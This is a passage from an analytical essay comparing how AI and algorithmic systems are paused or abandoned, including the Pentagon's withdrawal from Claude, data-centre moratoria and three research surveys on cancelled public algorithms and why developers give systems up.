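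The Pentagon's dependence on Claude slowed its withdrawal but probably hastened the decision to withdraw. Emil Michael was alarmed because the Pentagon had no alternative if Claude failed during a raid. The most important user concluded that it was too dependent on one supplier and turned against that supplier. Collingridge's dilemma of control would instead suggest that entrenchment delays both the decision and the withdrawal, since a technology acquires defenders as it spreads.

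### Large capital or legal claims are at stake

Much more money was at stake in data centres than in textbooks, so lawmakers mostly spared existing projects, which allowed restrictions to take effect quickly. New York's pause could begin on the day Hochul signed it partly because it exempted every application that was already complete. Port Washington's voters restricted future subsidies while construction continued on the $15 billion campus that had angered them.

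Yet South Korea's publishers could not save the textbooks' status, even though they say they had spent about 800 billion won. The Assembly passed the second law two weeks after the publishers' employees rallied outside. The publishers' suit for damages may cost the state money but does not return the textbooks to schools.

Anthropic's lawsuits may have added 27 days to the military's timetable. A customer sued over Fable 5 after the shutdown. Claimants generally sued after losing something, too late to prevent the stop.

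Capital also matters less when a stop preserves it. OpenAI kept its chips and its saved training runs while it paused.

### Part of the programme is secret

TIA survived partly because Congress wrote its exceptions into a classified annex and an agency with a secret budget took over some of the work. Journalists learned of this only through leaked emails and unnamed sources.

Secrecy delays a decision mainly before the first disclosure. After Unit 8200's secrets leaked, Microsoft acted within 50 days of the Guardian's report, although it could not read its customer's files. Secrecy also makes it hard to check compliance after a stop. The Pentagon has not published how many exemptions it granted for Claude, and OpenAI's first pause was apparently already over when the public learned of it.

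A government can also use secrecy to move faster. The Commerce Department sent its Fable 5 order privately to one company, without the notice and consultation that might have slowed the order down.

### Rivals continue

OpenAI paused twice in three months despite its competitors, but competition gave it a strong reason to keep the pauses short. Competition also helps explain why Google returned to classified work in 2026, after OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms.

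The Fable 5 order had a similar limit, because Lutnick had no power to switch off Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic says its tests found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

Local voters seem to have worried less about rivals. Limits won in 40 of 41 local contests even though developers could build elsewhere, because residents who mainly want quiet and cheap electricity get both when the data centre moves away. A government trying to reduce the danger from advanced AI gains much less if training moves to another country.

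The companies that offer substitutes for an AI developer's models are often also its rivals. OpenAI's models made it easier for the State Department to drop Claude, and they also make it harder for Anthropic to stop training for long.

### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

Eight hand-picked cases are too few to settle much, so it helps to check whether larger collections show the same pattern. The earliest, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), covers automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. These systems help officials make decisions or make decisions in their place, for example by flagging people for possible benefit fraud. The researchers asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly during 2020.

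Of the 61 cases, 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe (ten of those in the United Kingdom), and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half concerned policing and law. Authorities cancelled 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use.

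Agencies' own doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26, critical journalism to 24, legal action to 19, government concerns about privacy or fairness to 13, and a critical official review to 12. Political intervention contributed to only eight, problems with procurement or ownership to six, a company's withdrawal of its product to three, and other reasons to five. The categories overlap, with 147 reasons recorded in total, or about 2.4 per case.

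These counts are some evidence against deLeon's view that ideology mattered more than evaluation in ending programmes. Perhaps a bad evaluation does more damage to a piece of software than to an agency with staff and loyal beneficiaries. But "it didn't work" is also the easiest reason for an agency to give when it is under pressure from protesters and journalists. The eight cases in this comparison look much more political, partly because they were selected for that.

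Redden and colleagues also studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people. One case covers two Los Angeles police programmes and another has no dates, so their list gives start and end years for 12 systems. These systems lasted one to 11 years, with a median of four. The figures cover each system's whole lifetime, in some cases including years of planning, so they are longer than the decision times measured here.

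Deciding to shut down a system can take years when its owner resists. Australia's robodebt system, which wrongly pursued people for repayment of benefits and made them prove they owed nothing, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The delay came from getting the government to decide to stop, which was harder than turning off the software.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

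Redden and colleagues collected only systems that ended, but Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, also included systems that campaigns had so far failed to end. They drew on incident databases, earlier research and experts, then chose 40 well-documented cases from fields including policing, health care and chatbots. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

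They identified six phases from timelines of these cases. In *discovery* the public learns that a system exists or does harm. Critics gather evidence in *diagnosis* and spread it in *dissemination*. In *dialogue* the owner answers the critics, often with denials. In the *decision* phase the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it. *Death* covers the aftermath, including the move to another process and any compensation. Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones.

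The time these phases took ranged from days to years. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of harmful dieting advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. An association official accused her of lying, but two days after the post the association announced it would shut Tessa down. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing for 20 months before the public found out, and another 20 months passed before the city said the pilot had ended. Jordan has used an algorithm since 2019 to help decide which poor families get cash. The government changed it after complaints but did not abandon it.

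The speed of reversal varied as much in other cases. Within a week, British exam boards withdrew grades calculated by an algorithm, after students protested. Oregon dropped a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, though it had been piloting the tool for four years. In Arkansas, it took three years to get rid of an algorithm that cut home care for disabled people.

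Several of the researchers' explanations match the comparison above. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems on which other procedures depended. When courts struck down algorithms for allocating care, officials rushed to train human assessors because no substitute was ready. The association that ran Tessa also had little to replace it with, because it had dismissed its helpline staff and planned to send people to the chatbot. But it could still close Tessa almost at once because the service was stand-alone.

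Whether people know about a system may deserve to be an eighth feature. Consumer products were scaled back faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. A chatbot user can post a bad answer online the same day, but a Pittsburgh resident had no way of knowing that an algorithm was directing police patrols.

Johnson and colleagues also found that an explicit ban takes far less time than persuading a court to apply an older law. The systems in their set that ended through courts or executive enforcement all took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. City councils may have voted quickly to ban facial recognition and predictive policing, but Redden and colleagues found that these bans followed years of campaigning.

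Some of the 24 successes were very partial. Johnson and colleagues counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. PredPol, a predictive policing product, counts because Los Angeles stopped using it, although dozens of other American cities had contracts with its maker. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after losing Los Angeles. In 2023 another police-technology firm bought some of its intellectual property and kept versions of the algorithms running. Maven also continued after losing an important participant, Google.

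The study describes highly visible cases as "significantly more likely" to get a prompt response, but its comparisons are qualitative, with no statistical test. The researchers also chose the cases partly because plenty had been written about them. The finding is plausible, but 40 cases chosen this way can't show how large the effect is.

### Why developers give systems up

Many AI projects end before the public hears of them, so public campaigns explain only some reversals. Chappidi and Singh (2026) compared public and private cases in *To Build or Not to Build*. They searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies in October 2025 and found 91 cases of abandonment. Developers or users had abandoned 77 of these after deployment. They also surveyed people who work on AI systems, and 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects.

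| Reason contributing to abandonment | 91 public cases | 12 projects from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from those affected, experts or others | 45 or 48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development or use | 23 or 26 | 11 |
| Lack of money, skills or time | 4 | 6 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 or 10 | 8 |

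A case can have several reasons. Two figures are given where the paper's text and its summary table disagree. The survey counts here leave out five projects, included in the summary table, that went ahead against the respondent's judgement.

The columns differ sharply, partly because of where Chappidi and Singh looked. People report incidents because somebody was harmed or angry, so ethical concerns are bound to dominate an incident repository. The survey reached people through professional networks such as LinkedIn and covered only 12 projects, far too few for reliable percentages. Still, nearly all of these projects ran into technical trouble, such as unusable data, and half lacked resources. Most respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

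Owners may also explain a withdrawal by citing something more mundane than their critics' concerns. Stanford researchers withdrew a language model called Alpaca after concerns about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited the cost of keeping it running. If this is common, public statements understate the effect of political pressure. Officials who want a system shut down may find it easier to succeed by questioning its budget.

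Chappidi and Singh classify the stage at which projects ended and why, but they don't measure how long it took to end them. They found that many systems came back elsewhere or after a change. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and appointed a new board for it years later.

### How often systems end, and why

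All the systems Redden and colleagues collected had ended, compared with 60% of those Johnson and colleagues collected and about 4% of all the entries in the repository that Chappidi and Singh searched. These figures mostly reflect how the researchers chose their cases. The first two collections over-represent known cancellations, since few people write about a system that survived a complaint or one that an agency quietly switched off. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that stopped and later returned, so Fable 5 would not count as abandoned, and their sample can't show how often a stop lasts.

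Few of these cases resemble a frontier model. Redden and colleagues finished collecting their cases in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and most were tools for scoring or identifying people. The closest match in the other two studies is probably Galactica, a large language model. Meta withdrew its public demonstration within three days in 2022 but kept the model available to researchers. None of the three studies covers a pause in frontier training or a moratorium on data centres.

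The causes are also hard to separate. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and there are only eight cases here. Even the civilian and military users of Claude differed in several features at once, because the military had no approved substitute, had built Claude into more of its work, kept much of that work secret and was at war. A fairer test would need a military unit that relied just as heavily on one model but had an approved substitute on the same network. The Pentagon now has agreements with several model suppliers for its classified networks, so the effect of having a substitute should be easier to see the next time it drops one.
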